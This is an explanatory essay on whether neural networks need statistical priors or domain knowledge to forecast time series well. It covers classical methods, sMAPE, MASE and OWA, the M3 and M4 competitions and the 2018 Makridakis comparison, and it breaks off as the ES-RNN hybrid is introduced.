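# Does deep learning need statistical priors or domain knowledge to forecast time series well?

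## The question, the classical methods and how forecasts are scored

Time series forecasting means using the past values of a quantity, such as a shop's monthly sales, a country's yearly exports or the hourly load on a power grid, to predict its future values. A forecast's horizon is the number of steps ahead it reaches. Forecasters have long used short statistical formulas for this, and still do. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) uses three of these classical methods (Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA) on the grounds that they are easy to implement, need little computation and are robust across many kinds of series. A forecaster who chooses such a formula assumes in advance that the series has, say, a level, a trend and a pattern that repeats every twelve months, and uses the data only to estimate their sizes. A generic neural network is a flexible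 function with anything from dozens to millions of adjustable weights and none of these parts built in, so if sales peak every July, it has to learn that from examples.

The question is whether this is a handicap. A prior is an assumption about the series that a designer supplies and the model does not learn from the data. Domain knowledge is what people know about the thing being forecast, such as holidays, prices or the type of product. One position is that networks need such structure supplied. Its best-known support is a comparison by Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (2018), in which the statistical methods beat the machine-learning ones on 1,045 monthly series. A second position is that the best forecasts come from combining a statistical model with a network. The organisers of the M4 forecasting competition leaned this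 way in *The M4 Competition*, after such a hybrid came first. The third is that a generic deep network is enough. Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues argued this in *N-BEATS* (2019), which introduced the network of that name.

### Level, trend and season

An invented lemonade shop would sell 1,000 bottles in its first January, and 10 more each month after that, if the time of year had no effect. Its actual sales are that figure multiplied by 0.8 in January and February, 0.9 in March, 1.0 in April, 1.1 in May, 1.2 in June, 1.3 in July, 1.2 in August, 1.0 in September and 0.9 from October to December.

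| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 800 | 808 | 918 | 1,030 | 1,144 | 1,260 | 1,378 | 1,284 | 1,080 | 981 | 990 | 999 |
| Year 2 | 896 | 904 | 1,026 | 1,150 | 1,276 | 1,404 | 1,534 | 1,428 | 1,200 | 1,089 | 1,098 | 1,107 |
| Year 3 | 992 | 1,000 | 1,134 | 1,270 | 1,408 | 1,548 | 1,690 | 1,572 | 1,320 | 1,197 | 1,206 | 1,215 |

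The level is the value of the series with the season removed, which is 1,350 in the last December. The trend is the 10 bottles a month, and the season is the set of twelve factors. Real sales would also have noise. The University of New Mexico lecture slides *Ch3. Time series decomposition* use a separate term, cycle, for rises and falls without a fixed period, such as booms and recessions. The exponential smoothing methods below have no component for cycles.

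A forecaster who did not know the factors would have to estimate them. The M4 competition's benchmark methods do this with a procedure described in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019). They compute a centred twelve-month average around each month, which smooths out the seasonal pattern, and divide the month's actual sales by it. For the first July, sales of 1,378 divided by an average of 1,060 give a ratio of 1.3. They do this for every month with half a year of data on both sides, average the ratios for each calendar month, and rescale the twelve results so that their mean is 1. On the shop's data, the estimates are within half a percent of the true factors. Dividing sales by the factors, which is called deseasonalising, leaves a smooth series of 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and so on up to 1,350. The forecaster then forecasts this series and multiplies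 the factors back in.

Detrending is similar. We can fit a straight line and subtract it, or replace each value with its change from the month before, which is called differencing. Differencing the shop's deseasonalised series leaves a column of 10s, so even the simplest forecasting method will predict another 10. Adding that to the last deseasonalised value, 1,350, gives 1,360, and multiplying by January's seasonal factor of 0.8 gives a forecast of 1,088 bottles for the coming January.

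This procedure depends on someone specifying the length of the season, such as twelve months, in advance. Before deseasonalising, the M4 benchmarks do test whether the series' correlation with itself at a lag of one season has a p-value of 10% or less. Castle and colleagues point out that this test finds seasonality too often because it assumes neighbouring values are almost uncorrelated, when in the M4 data they are nearly always correlated. On daily data, it found five-day patterns that did not exist. When a prior like this is wrong, the method builds a false seasonal pattern into every forecast.

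### The classical methods

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same month a year earlier, $\hat y_{T+h}=y_{T+h-12}$ for horizons $h$ up to 12, where $T$ is the last observed month. It assumes that the seasonal pattern repeats without growth. For the shop's next January, it gives 992.

Naive2 repeats the last seasonally adjusted value and reapplies the seasonal factor, so its January forecast is 1,350 × 0.8 = 1,080. It assumes the level follows a random walk, so the best guess for the future level is today's level. Naive2 is the reference method of the M competitions.

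Simple exponential smoothing (SES) keeps a running level, $\ell_t=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}$, and forecasts that level for every horizon. The OTexts online textbook chapter *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* rewrites this as $\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+\alpha e_t$, where $e_t$ is the latest one-step error. So $\alpha$ is the share of each error treated as a lasting change in the level. At $\alpha=1$ the method becomes a random walk, and at $\alpha=0$ the level never changes. SES lets the level change over time but doesn't model a trend, so with $\alpha=0.5$ the level lags behind the shop's growth and is 1,340 in the last December.

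Holt's method adds a slope $b_t$, which it smooths in the same manner as the level:

$$\ell_t=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}),\qquad b_t=\beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1})+(1-\beta)b_{t-1},\qquad \hat y_{t+h}=\ell_t+h\,b_t .$$

The assumption is that the current slope continues in a straight line for as long as the forecast runs.

The damped trend weakens that assumption. Its forecast is $\ell_t+(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)\,b_t$, with $\phi$ between 0 and 1, so each further month adds less growth than the one before. With $\phi=0.9$, the shop's deseasonalised sales would level off at 1,440. McKenzie and Gardner (2010) recall that they invented the method for a pragmatic reason, because results from the first M competition had shown that straight-line projections were often too optimistic or too pessimistic. People had learned something about trends in general from many series and wrote it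 into a formula for use on single series.

Holt-Winters gives the season its own smoothed component, so the twelve factors can drift over the years. The user still sets the period and chooses whether the season adds a constant amount or multiplies the level. In the shop's data, the July peak is 318 bottles above the underlying figure in the first year and 390 above it in the third, so multiplying is the better choice.

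ETS (error, trend, seasonal) is a notation that covers the whole exponential smoothing family. OTexts' *7.4 A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods* combines three kinds of trend (none, additive, damped) with three kinds of season (none, additive, multiplicative) to give nine methods. Each can have additive or multiplicative errors, which makes eighteen models. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) counts thirty because it also includes multiplicative trends, which the textbook omits since they tend to forecast badly. Software picks one model for each series, on the assumption that at least one of them fits.

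ARIMA differences the series until its statistical behaviour no longer changes over time, then predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors. Its priors are that differencing is enough to make the series stable and that the model is linear with constant weights. ARIMA overlaps heavily with smoothing, since SES and Holt's method are both special cases of it. *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) describes a stepwise search that chooses the model automatically.

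Theta, the most accurate method of the M3 competition, needs a few more lines. Fioruci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2015), in *The Optimised Theta Method*, give the steps. Test for a season and remove it if there is one. Fit a straight line $a+bt$ to what remains. Then form "theta lines",

$$Z_t(\theta)=\theta\,y_t+(1-\theta)(a+bt).$$

$Z(0)$ is the straight line, and $Z(2)$ is the series with every departure from the line doubled. Theta extends $Z(0)$ as a line, forecasts $Z(2)$ by SES, averages the two forecasts with equal weights and restores the seasonality. Equal weights are the natural choice because the average of $Z(0)$ and $Z(2)$ is exactly the original series. The line grows at the full slope and the SES forecast is flat, so the average grows at half the slope. Theta therefore implicitly assumes that about half of the past trend will continue.

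The last method is the ensemble, which takes the plain mean or median of several models' forecasts. The competitions used one called Comb, the mean of the SES, Holt and damped forecasts. An ensemble assumes only that its members' errors partly cancel.

Here is how the methods' forecasts differ on the lemonade series, next to their scores on all 3,003 series of the M3 competition. The scores are sMAPE, a percentage error defined below. The score for Comb comes from Oreshkin and colleagues, and the others come from Makridakis and colleagues. The lemonade forecasts use $\alpha=0.5$ for SES and $\phi=0.9$ for the damped trend. Holt, damped and Theta start from the true level of 1,350 and slope of 10.

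| Method | Trend assumed | Next January | Next December | M3 sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | none | 1,080 | 1,215 | 15.5 |
| SES | none | 1,072 | 1,206 | 14.4 |
| Holt | all of it | 1,088 | 1,323 | 14.6 |
| Damped | fading | 1,087 | 1,273 | 13.6 |
| Comb | average of the three above | 1,082 | 1,267 | 13.5 |
| Theta | half of it | 1,084 | 1,269 | 13.0 |

The choice of method hardly matters one month ahead. A year ahead, the Holt and SES forecasts are 117 bottles apart, and the damped, Comb and Theta forecasts are roughly midway between them, within 6 bottles of one another. These three methods also have the best scores in the table. Their forecasts are this close because of the invented settings, and real software would estimate $\alpha$ and $\phi$ for each series. But the order of the scores suggests that much of the benefit of the classical methods comes from extrapolating trends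 cautiously. Castle and colleagues put "dampen trends" first among their forecasting principles. They also studied why Theta does well by reducing it to a random walk plus half the average past growth and a small correction for the last error, which they describe as simple but effective.

### sMAPE, MASE and OWA

To compare methods over thousands of series in different units, one needs errors without units. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the average size of the actual value and the forecast:

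$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{200}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|+|\hat y_{T+h}|}.$$

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average error by the average error that a seasonal naive forecast would have made on the historical data. With $e_h$ the error $h$ steps ahead, $m$ the number of periods in a season and $Q$ the seasonal naive forecast's average error, the formula is

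$$\text{MASE}=\frac{|e_1|+|e_2|+\dots+|e_H|}{H\,Q},\qquad Q=\frac{|y_{m+1}-y_1|+|y_{m+2}-y_2|+\dots+|y_T-y_{T-m}|}{T-m}.$$

The overall weighted average (OWA), which the M4 competition used for its ranking, compares both with Naive2:

$$\text{OWA}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right).$$

Naive2 therefore scores 1, and lower is better on all three measures. Suppose the shop sells 1,100, 1,120 and 1,230 bottles in the first three months of its fourth year.

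| | Actual | Holt | Error | Naive2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,100 | 1,088 | 12 | 1,080 | 20 |
| February | 1,120 | 1,096 | 24 | 1,080 | 40 |
| March | 1,230 | 1,242 | 12 | 1,215 | 15 |

Holt's three percentage terms are 1.10, 2.17 and 0.97, so its sMAPE is their average, 1.41, compared with 2.23 for Naive2. Holt's mean error is 16 bottles. Over the three years of history, each month differed from the same month a year before by 120 bottles on average, so Holt's MASE is 16/120, or 0.133. Naive2's mean error of 25 bottles gives a MASE of 0.208. Dividing Holt's scores by Naive2's gives 0.632 for sMAPE and 0.640 for MASE, and the average of these ratios is the OWA, 0.636. Margins over Naive2 are much smaller in real competitions because real series are noisy. The winner of M4 scored 0.821. M4's organisers averaged sMAPE and MASE over all the series before dividing by Naive2's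 averages.

Despite its name, sMAPE is not symmetric. If the true value is 100, a forecast of 120 scores 18.2 and a forecast of 80 scores 22.2, so the measure slightly favours methods that forecast too high, as Castle and colleagues show in general terms. MASE becomes infinite when a series repeats exactly from season to season. Its printed formula also varies slightly between papers. In Oreshkin and colleagues' version, the average in the denominator includes the test period, which would change Holt's score from 0.133 to 0.135. Scores from different papers can therefore differ in the third digit even when the forecasts are identical.

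### The M3 and M4 data

Most of the argument has relied on two collections of time series from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. M3, whose results appeared in 2000, has 3,003 series. M4 has 100,000 and ran from January to May 2018, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. Both cover business, industry, finance, economic statistics and population. Competitors received the earlier part of each series, and the organisers held back the last part for scoring. The series lengths below, from Oreshkin and colleagues, include the held-back part.

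| Frequency | Horizon | M3 series | M3 mean length | M4 series | M4 mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 | 645 | 28.4 | 23,000 | 37.3 |
| Quarterly | 8 | 756 | 48.9 | 24,000 | 100.2 |
| Monthly | 18 | 1,428 | 117.3 | 48,000 | 234.3 |
| Weekly | 13 | – | – | 359 | 1,035.0 |
| Daily | 14 | – | – | 4,227 | 2,371.4 |
| Hourly | 48 | – | – | 414 | 901.9 |
| Other | 8 | 174 | 76.6 | – | – |

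Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of M4, so a method could forecast all the hourly series badly with little effect on its overall score. M3's overall score is weighted further towards monthly data. It averages sMAPE over individual forecasts, and each monthly series has eighteen, so monthly series get 69% of the weight although they are under half of the series.

Many of these series are very short. An M3 yearly series has about 28 observations on average, which leaves about 22 for fitting a model after the six test years are held out. The shortest yearly series in M4 leaves 13. Series this short cannot support models with many parameters. The textbook section *12.7 Forecasting very short time series* describes an automatic ARIMA search on the 144 series of the first M competition that had fewer than 20 observations. The search chose a model with no parameters for 54 of them,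 a model with one parameter for 73, and a model with as many as three for only two.

The organisers also made the series anonymous. A competitor might know that a series was monthly and came from industry, but not which product or country it described or, in many cases, which years it covered. Castle and colleagues note that this rules out subject-matter expertise. M3 and M4 can therefore test priors about the shape of a series, such as trend and seasonality, but they provide almost no evidence about domain knowledge.

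### Local and global models, and where a prior can enter a network

The classical methods are normally local models, meaning that the forecaster estimates $\alpha$, the slope and the seasonal factors separately for each series. A global model shares its parameters across many series. A neural network can be either, and the choice greatly affects how much data it is trained on. Makridakis and colleagues trained the simplest of their networks separately on each series, using between 63 and 108 months of data. It had up to five inputs and eleven hidden units, and so at most 78 weights. Oreshkin and colleagues trained each of their networks on all the series of one frequency together. For M4's monthly data, that is 48,000 series with about 216 months each for fitting, or about ten million values. Assuming a fixed twelve-month season is valuable for a network with 63 data points, but may be much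 less so for one trained on 48,000 monthly series.

Designers can put a prior into a network in five places:

1. Preprocessing changes the data before the network receives them. In the earlier study that Makridakis and colleagues extended, the researchers took logarithms, deseasonalised and rescaled every series, and also tried differencing.
2. The architecture can limit which shapes the network is able to produce. One version of N-BEATS has blocks that can output only low-degree polynomials in time, which makes them draw slow trends, and blocks that can output only sums of sines and cosines.
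3. The loss function is the error that training drives down. If it divides each error by that of a seasonal naive forecast, as MASE does, then the length of the season is already part of it.
4. The inputs can include more than past values: the month of the year, a marker for public holidays, planned prices. Most domain knowledge comes in this way. The length of the input window, the stretch of past values that the network receives, is also somebody's choice.
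5. The training data are the least visible route. A designer decides which series the network learns from, and can add artificial ones built out of trends and seasons. This strains the definition of a prior, because the network does learn the pattern from data, but from data that someone may have picked for having the pattern.

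## The case that neural networks need statistical help

The argument for supplying structure starts with a count of weights and data points. Most early studies used the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which feeds weighted sums of the last $N$ values into $K$ "hidden units" and adds up their outputs:

$$\hat y_t=c+\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k\,g\Big(b_k+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_{ik}\,y_{t-i}\Big),\qquad g(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

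The function $g$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The formula is attractive because, with enough hidden units, it can approximate almost any relation between past and future values. It has $(N+2)K+1$ weights, which comes to 78 for the largest MLPs in the 2018 comparison. The shortest series there had only 58 examples for estimating those weights, because each example needs five earlier months. Holt's method has only two smoothing parameters and two starting values. A network with more weights than examples can come close to reproducing the past exactly, and then it carries the effects of one-off events, such as a strike or a wet July, into its forecasts.

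Business series are also non-stationary, which means their level or behaviour shifts over time. The lemonade shop's sales range from 800 to 1,690 bottles over its three years, but should reach 1,846 in the fourth July. A network's hidden units tend to flatten out beyond the range of the training data, so its forecast stops growing. *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) argues that machine-learning methods assume little about the data, so "their performance relies heavily on adequate data availability", especially for series with trend and seasonality. In their 2018 comparison, Makridakis and colleagues pointed out that, unlike chess and Go, forecasting involves noise and rules that can change without notice, and that the forecast itself sometimes alters the outcome.

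In an earlier case study, *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, the statisticians Faraway and Chatfield (1998) used a famous series, the monthly number of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960. They fitted networks to the first eleven years and forecast the twelfth. Even a tiny network, with two inputs (last month and the same month a year earlier), two hidden units and nine weights, settled on seven different solutions when they restarted the fitting routine from different random weights. They therefore refitted every model at least 50 times and kept the best. They also found that a network could fit the past well and forecast badly, and concluded that it was "unwise to apply NN models blindly". Rather than abandon networks, they wanted an analyst to choose the inputs, using what forecasters already know about monthly data.

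### Can a network learn a season from raw data?

Researchers had been arguing about this since around 1990, when *Neural Networks as Forecasting Experts* (Patil, 1990), a master's thesis, gave the optimistic answer. The thesis used 111 series from the first M competition without deseasonalising or detrending them. For monthly series, the networks received either the last 12 or 24 values. Patil's earlier work with Ramesh Sharda, on 75 of these series, had found that simple networks forecast one step ahead about as well as an automatic ARIMA program.

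Patil also examined one trained network. In monthly series 463, values were positively correlated with those from the same month a year earlier. The network's forecasts for the test months had the same correlation, and the network had put positive weights on the year-earlier value. It had no explicit information that a year has twelve months, although it was designed with exactly twelve inputs.

This is one series, and the thesis never compares these networks with networks trained on deseasonalised data. The design also had a serious problem with trends. Patil meant the network to be free of assumptions, but rescaled each window of past values to run from 0 to 1 and applied the S-shaped function $g$ to the output as well, so the forecast could never exceed the highest value in the window. For the lemonade shop, that caps next July's forecast at 1,690 bottles, 156 short of the true figure.

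*Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts*, published in *Management Science*, reported that networks did significantly better than traditional methods on monthly and quarterly series from the same competition. Those networks had statistical help, because Hill and colleagues had trained them on deseasonalised data. A follow-up, *Time series forecasting using neural networks* (1999), compared them with networks trained on the raw data. On the 68 monthly series, where there was seasonality, the networks trained on deseasonalised data were significantly more accurate. The follow-up suggests that inconsistent handling of seasonality may explain why earlier studies had disagreed.

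Zhang and Qi (2005) supported this view more strongly. They compared neural networks with seasonal ARIMA models on simulated and real series, and found that the networks could not capture seasonal or trend variation effectively from raw data. Removing either the trend or the seasonality could reduce errors dramatically, and removing both worked best.

The best way to remove a trend depends on what kind of trend it is. A series may fluctuate around a fixed line, so that a shock fades, or it may be a random walk with drift, in which every shock permanently shifts the level. Subtracting a fitted line suits the first kind and differencing suits the second, but statistical tests often can't tell them apart. Qi and Zhang (2008), in *Trend Time–Series Modeling and Forecasting With Neural Networks*, simulated eight kinds of trending series, 100 of each, with 250 observations per series. They gave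 networks the raw values, the date alone, the values minus a fitted line, or the differences between consecutive values. Subtracting a line worked best when the true trend was a straight line. Differencing worked best for random walks, near-random walks, and curved trends, and the two methods were about equal when the trend had a break in it. Using only the date was worst for broken and curved trends, and much worse than differencing on random walks. They recommended differencing when the kind of trend is uncertain.

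Patil showed that a network can learn a yearly pattern if its inputs reach back a year. The later studies showed that networks usually forecast better when a statistical procedure removes the pattern first. Both can be true, which resolves much of this dispute. A few years of monthly data include only a few Julys to learn from, and a procedure that is given the length of the season can make better use of them.

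### Networks in M3 and NN3

The one automated neural network in M3 had an sMAPE of 14.1, which put it behind Theta and damped smoothing but ahead of SES and Holt. This is a better result than neural networks' later reputation would suggest.

A few years later, the NN3 competition gave network researchers a contest of their own. As Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos (2011), in *Advances in forecasting with neural networks?*, describe it, the organisers took 111 monthly industry series from M3, chosen to include long and short series, with and without seasonality. They received 59 submissions. These scores are from the table that Makridakis and colleagues reproduce:

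| Method | Type | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | statistical | 14.89 | 1.13 |
| Echo state network (Ilies and colleagues) | network | 15.18 | 1.25 |
| Damped trend | statistical | 15.90 | 1.17 |
| SES | statistical | 16.42 | 1.21 |
| M3's automated network | network | 16.81 | 1.21 |

An echo state network keeps a large set of random connections fixed and trains only its output weights. It was the only network to beat damped trend smoothing on sMAPE, but it ranked eleventh on MASE, behind damped trend smoothing and SES.

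The two groups of researchers interpret these results very differently. Makridakis and colleagues emphasise that no machine-learning method beat Theta, which was by then a decade old. Crone and colleagues report that the echo state approach beat every other method on the short seasonal series, which were the hardest subset and the one on which the scarce-data argument predicts networks should fail. They also found that ensembles of networks and related methods did better than combinations of statistical ones. However, the top method overall was a new and complex statistical one. NN3 supports the pessimists less strongly than they claimed, although the typical entrant did lose to a short formula.

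### The 2018 comparison

The study that made the case famous grew out of a failed attempt to replicate a 2017 journal article. The article had reported remarkably accurate neural network forecasts of stock prices, which behave almost like random walks. Makridakis and colleagues asked for the details, first directly and then through the journal's editor, but never got them. They found few studies that compared machine learning with simple alternatives, so they ran their own.

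The study used 1,045 monthly M3 series with 81 to 126 observations and held out the last 18 months of each. Ahmed and colleagues had tested eight machine-learning methods on these series in 2010, but no statistical methods. The new study added two recurrent networks and eight statistical methods. A recurrent network reads its inputs in order and carries a summary forward from one step to the next. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that help it retain information for longer.

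Before comparing methods, the researchers tested the MLP with different kinds of preprocessing. In this test, the network forecast each of the 18 held-out months one step ahead, using the true values of earlier months as inputs. The Box-Cox transformation in the table is a family of power functions, including the logarithm, that evens out the size of fluctuations when they grow with the level of the series.

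| Preprocessing for the MLP | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.15 | 0.67 |
| Logarithm | 8.99 | 0.67 |
| Box-Cox | 8.97 | 0.67 |
| Subtracting a straight line | 10.43 | 0.65 |
| Differencing | 11.87 | 0.86 |
| Deseasonalising | 8.16 | 0.57 |
| Box-Cox and deseasonalising | 7.96 | 0.56 |
| Deseasonalising and straight line | 9.56 | 0.56 |
| Box-Cox and straight line | 9.07 | 0.64 |
| All three | 8.39 | 0.55 |

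ETS scored 7.19 on the untransformed data, 1.96 points better than the raw-data network. Deseasonalising with Box-Cox closed 1.19 points of that gap, which is good evidence that this network needed help with seasonality.

The results for trend are mixed. Differencing made the forecasts much worse, which seems to contradict Qi and Zhang, but their simulated series had no seasonality, and here differencing was applied to data that were still seasonal. The lemonade shop's raw monthly changes range from −204 to +118 bottles in the first year alone, so the network would have to predict those jumps. The researchers did not try differencing after deseasonalising. They did try subtracting a straight line, which raised sMAPE and slightly lowered MASE. They trusted MASE more, so they used all three steps for the main comparison, although this raised the MLP's sMAPE by 0.43 points.

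They also chose this preprocessing by its accuracy on the held-out months. That would normally give the MLP an unfair advantage, but it still lost.

Here are the main results. The fit column gives the squared error on the historical data, scaled by the size of the series. The last two columns are for forecasts of all 18 months made from the end of the history. The researchers ran these only for the two best machine-learning methods, and I give the best variant of each.

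| Method | One-step sMAPE | One-step MASE | Fit | 18-month sMAPE | 18-month MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 7.23 | 0.48 | 2.36 | 10.89 | 0.90 |
| Comb | 7.20 | 0.48 | 2.32 | 10.97 | 0.91 |
| Damped | 7.19 | 0.48 | 2.33 | 11.02 | 0.92 |
| ETS | 7.12 | 0.47 | 2.30 | 11.26 | 0.92 |
| SES | 7.25 | 0.49 | 2.38 | 11.26 | 0.97 |
| ARIMA | 7.19 | 0.47 | 2.59 | 11.28 | 0.89 |
| Holt | 7.32 | 0.48 | 2.35 | 11.51 | 0.94 |
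| Naive2 | 8.58 | 0.56 | 3.66 | 12.77 | 1.05 |
| Bayesian neural network | 8.17 | 0.53 | 2.11 | 12.09 | 0.93 |
| MLP | 8.39 | 0.55 | 2.11 | 12.29 | 0.96 |
| Support vector regression | 8.88 | 0.61 | 2.11 | – | – |
| Gaussian process | 9.14 | 0.62 | 2.09 | – | – |
| Simple recurrent network | 9.48 | 0.54 | 1.98 | – | – |
| Generalised regression network | 9.49 | 0.67 | 1.80 | – | – |
| Radial basis function network | 9.57 | 0.71 | 1.66 | – | – |
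| Regression tree | 10.28 | 0.74 | 1.74 | – | – |
| Nearest neighbours | 11.49 | 0.80 | 3.30 | – | – |
| LSTM | 11.67 | 0.72 | 1.84 | – | – |

In one-step-ahead forecasts, every statistical method except Naive2 beat every machine-learning method on both measures. Naive2 had a lower sMAPE than eight of the ten machine-learning methods, and the LSTM, the most modern method in the study, came last.

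Over 18 months, Theta's sMAPE was 10.89 and the best network's was 12.09, about 11% higher. The difference is much smaller on MASE, where the Bayesian network scored 0.93, better than Holt and SES and within 5% of ARIMA, which scored best. For months 13 to 18, the network scored 1.20, level with Comb and slightly better than ETS and damped smoothing. The abstract's statement that the machine-learning methods were "dominated across both accuracy measures" at all horizons is therefore too strong, although the best statistical method did beat the best network at every range of horizons. sMAPE heavily weights series with large percentage errors, so the networks may have done worst on the volatile series.

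The gap also grew with the horizon. In a breakdown that Makridakis and colleagues published in 2022, the Bayesian network's sMAPE was 7.92 for the first held-out month, against 8.24 for ETS, but 13.03 against 10.92 by the twelfth. These networks used each month's forecast as an input for the next, so their errors accumulated. The researchers tried to avoid this with an MLP that produced all 18 forecasts at once (13.49) and with 18 separate MLPs (12.77), but the MLP that forecast one month at a time did better (12.29). The 18 MLPs also took about 4,000 times as long to run as the naive forecast, compared with 1.7 times for Theta.

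The fit column is the most direct evidence that the networks were fitting noise. The four methods that fitted the past most closely were the radial basis function network, the regression tree, the generalised regression network and the LSTM, and all four forecast worse than Naive2. ARIMA had a larger fitting error than the MLP but a much smaller forecasting error. Nearest neighbours was an exception, doing badly at both. Makridakis and colleagues attribute ARIMA's advantage to its selection rule, Akaike's information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra parameter. The MLP was limited only by a cap of 500 training iterations, which could be too many for one series and too few for another. The best network was the Bayesian one, which is consistent with this explanation because its training method starts from assumptions about the likely size of the weights. Those assumptions are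 also a prior, but a general one that includes nothing about trends or seasons.

The study attracted plenty of criticism. One commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog complained that the researchers had picked statistical methods for their success in M3 and then tested them on M3 data. This can't explain much of the result, because SES and Holt had lost to M3's automated network in the original competition but here beat all ten machine-learning methods on sMAPE one step ahead. The commenter's better point was that the MLP came from a package built on a neural network simulator whose current version seemed to date from 1995. Another objection was that the researchers had tuned the preprocessing on the MLP and applied it to everything else.

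### The five-month window

The raw-data result has a more basic problem. On raw data, no network in the study received the value from the same month a year earlier or any indication of what month it was. The researchers let cross-validation choose between one and five past months as inputs for the MLP, and gave both recurrent networks three.

In the lemonade shop example, first-year sales of 981 in October and 990 in November are followed by 999, while sales of 990 in November and 999 in December are followed by 896. The inputs differ by less than 1%, but the correct forecasts differ by more than 10%. A third month of input would separate the two cases, because the first window would then start with September's 1,080 and the second with October's 981. A short window can therefore reveal the time of year through the shape of the curve if the series has no noise. With a few percent of noise,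 inferring the time of year this way becomes guesswork, whereas the previous January's sales of 800 would point directly to a fall.

Deseasonalising fixed this without a longer input window. The seasonal factors are averages over every year in the history, so they gave the network information about earlier Januaries that its own inputs lacked. The improvement from 9.15 to 8.16 therefore combines the benefits of a prior and of more data, and it can't show that networks are unable to learn seasonality. Patil's networks, which had 12 or 24 months of inputs, are better evidence on that question.

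Lengthening the window to twelve months would have required far more weights. The researchers used $2N+1$ hidden units for $N$ inputs, so the network would have had 25 hidden units and 351 weights, with only 51 training examples from the shortest series. Faraway and Chatfield's alternative, which uses only last month and the same month last year as inputs, needs nine weights, but choosing those two inputs assumes a yearly pattern. For a network trained on one short series, the way to fix the window without adding so many weights is to supply a prior, as the pessimists had recommended.

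The short window explains less of the networks' poor performance on deseasonalised data, where they still lost even though the task is mainly to estimate the current level and trend. Five months are often, but not always, enough to estimate the level. In simple exponential smoothing (SES), the share of the weight on values more than five months old is $(1-\alpha)^5$, which is 3% for $\alpha=0.5$, but 33% for $\alpha=0.2$ and 59% for $\alpha=0.1$. On a noisy series with a slowly changing level, a five-month window therefore discards much of the data SES uses. But Naive2 uses only one month, and the MLP, with up to five, reduced the error only from 8.58 to 8.39, so the short window was not the only problem.

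Overfitting is a good candidate for the MLP and the LSTM. With six units, the LSTM had at least 199 weights for each series, and it was a strange choice for the job: its advantage is a long memory, and it had three months to remember. The simple recurrent network is harder to explain this way. The researchers gave it linear functions throughout, and a chain of linear functions is itself linear. However many weights it had, its forecast was a constant plus three multiples of recent values. A model that rigid has little room to fit noise, and yet its sMAPE was 9.48. (Its MASE of 0.54 was second only to the Bayesian network among the ten.)

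Part of the trouble may have come from the statistical help itself, since a badly chosen prior can hurt a network as much as a missing one. Subtracting a straight line from the deseasonalised data improved the MLP's fit from 2.10 to 2.01 but worsened its sMAPE from 8.16 to 9.56, the same pattern the researchers blamed on flexible networks. In the 18-month test, they then added the line back to the forecasts at full slope, while damped smoothing and Theta scored well by reducing the trend.

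The remaining rival explanation is that each network had only one series to learn from, which the authors addressed when they reran the comparison in 2022. Even in 2018, they did not regard the result as permanent. They noted that ARIMA's sMAPE was 17.9 in the first M competition and 11.28 in their own comparison, on different data, and they credited better automatic model selection. They recommended deseasonalising the data first, stopping training before the network fits noise, and giving networks the statistical forecasts as inputs. They also wrote that effective machine-learning methods should eventually work out their own preprocessing.

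### The six pure machine-learning entries in M4

M4 was a harder test of the sceptics' view, because other people built the networks and had far more data to train them on. Six teams entered methods that the organisers classed as pure machine learning. *The M4 Competition* reports that none of the six beat Comb, and only one beat Naive2. Oreshkin and colleagues list the six methods' ranks as 23rd to 57th out of 60, and the best one's OWA as 0.915. That is 8.5% better than Naive2, less than half the winning hybrid's improvement. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts.

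This was strong evidence for anyone choosing a method in 2018, because five specialist teams had done worse than repeating the last seasonally adjusted value. It is much weaker evidence about neural networks in general, since six entries are a small sample of what people might have built. Makridakis and colleagues later wrote that mature deep-learning packages for forecasting did not exist when they ran their own study in early 2017, and that nobody in M4 had used a deep-learning model. They were evidently not counting the network inside the winning hybrid.

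## The case for joining a statistical model to a network

The method that won M4, ES-RNN, combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network. Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, designed it. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018), in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, argue that the two parts have different weaknesses. Holt-Winters smoothing can't learn from other series, and it uses a straight-line trend mainly because straight lines are easy to fit. A network trained on thousands of series can learn how trends usually bend, but its forecasts tend to be too close to an average response to suit the individual series. Seasonality was a particular problem in M4 because the series had many different seasonal patterns and no dates attached, so a shared network had no information about which values were from January. Smyl therefore modeled the level and the season with smoothing formulas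 fitted to each series, and used a network shared by many series of the same frequency to model the trend.

### How ES-RNN makes a forecast

For monthly data, Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, updates a level and a set of seasonal factors for each series:

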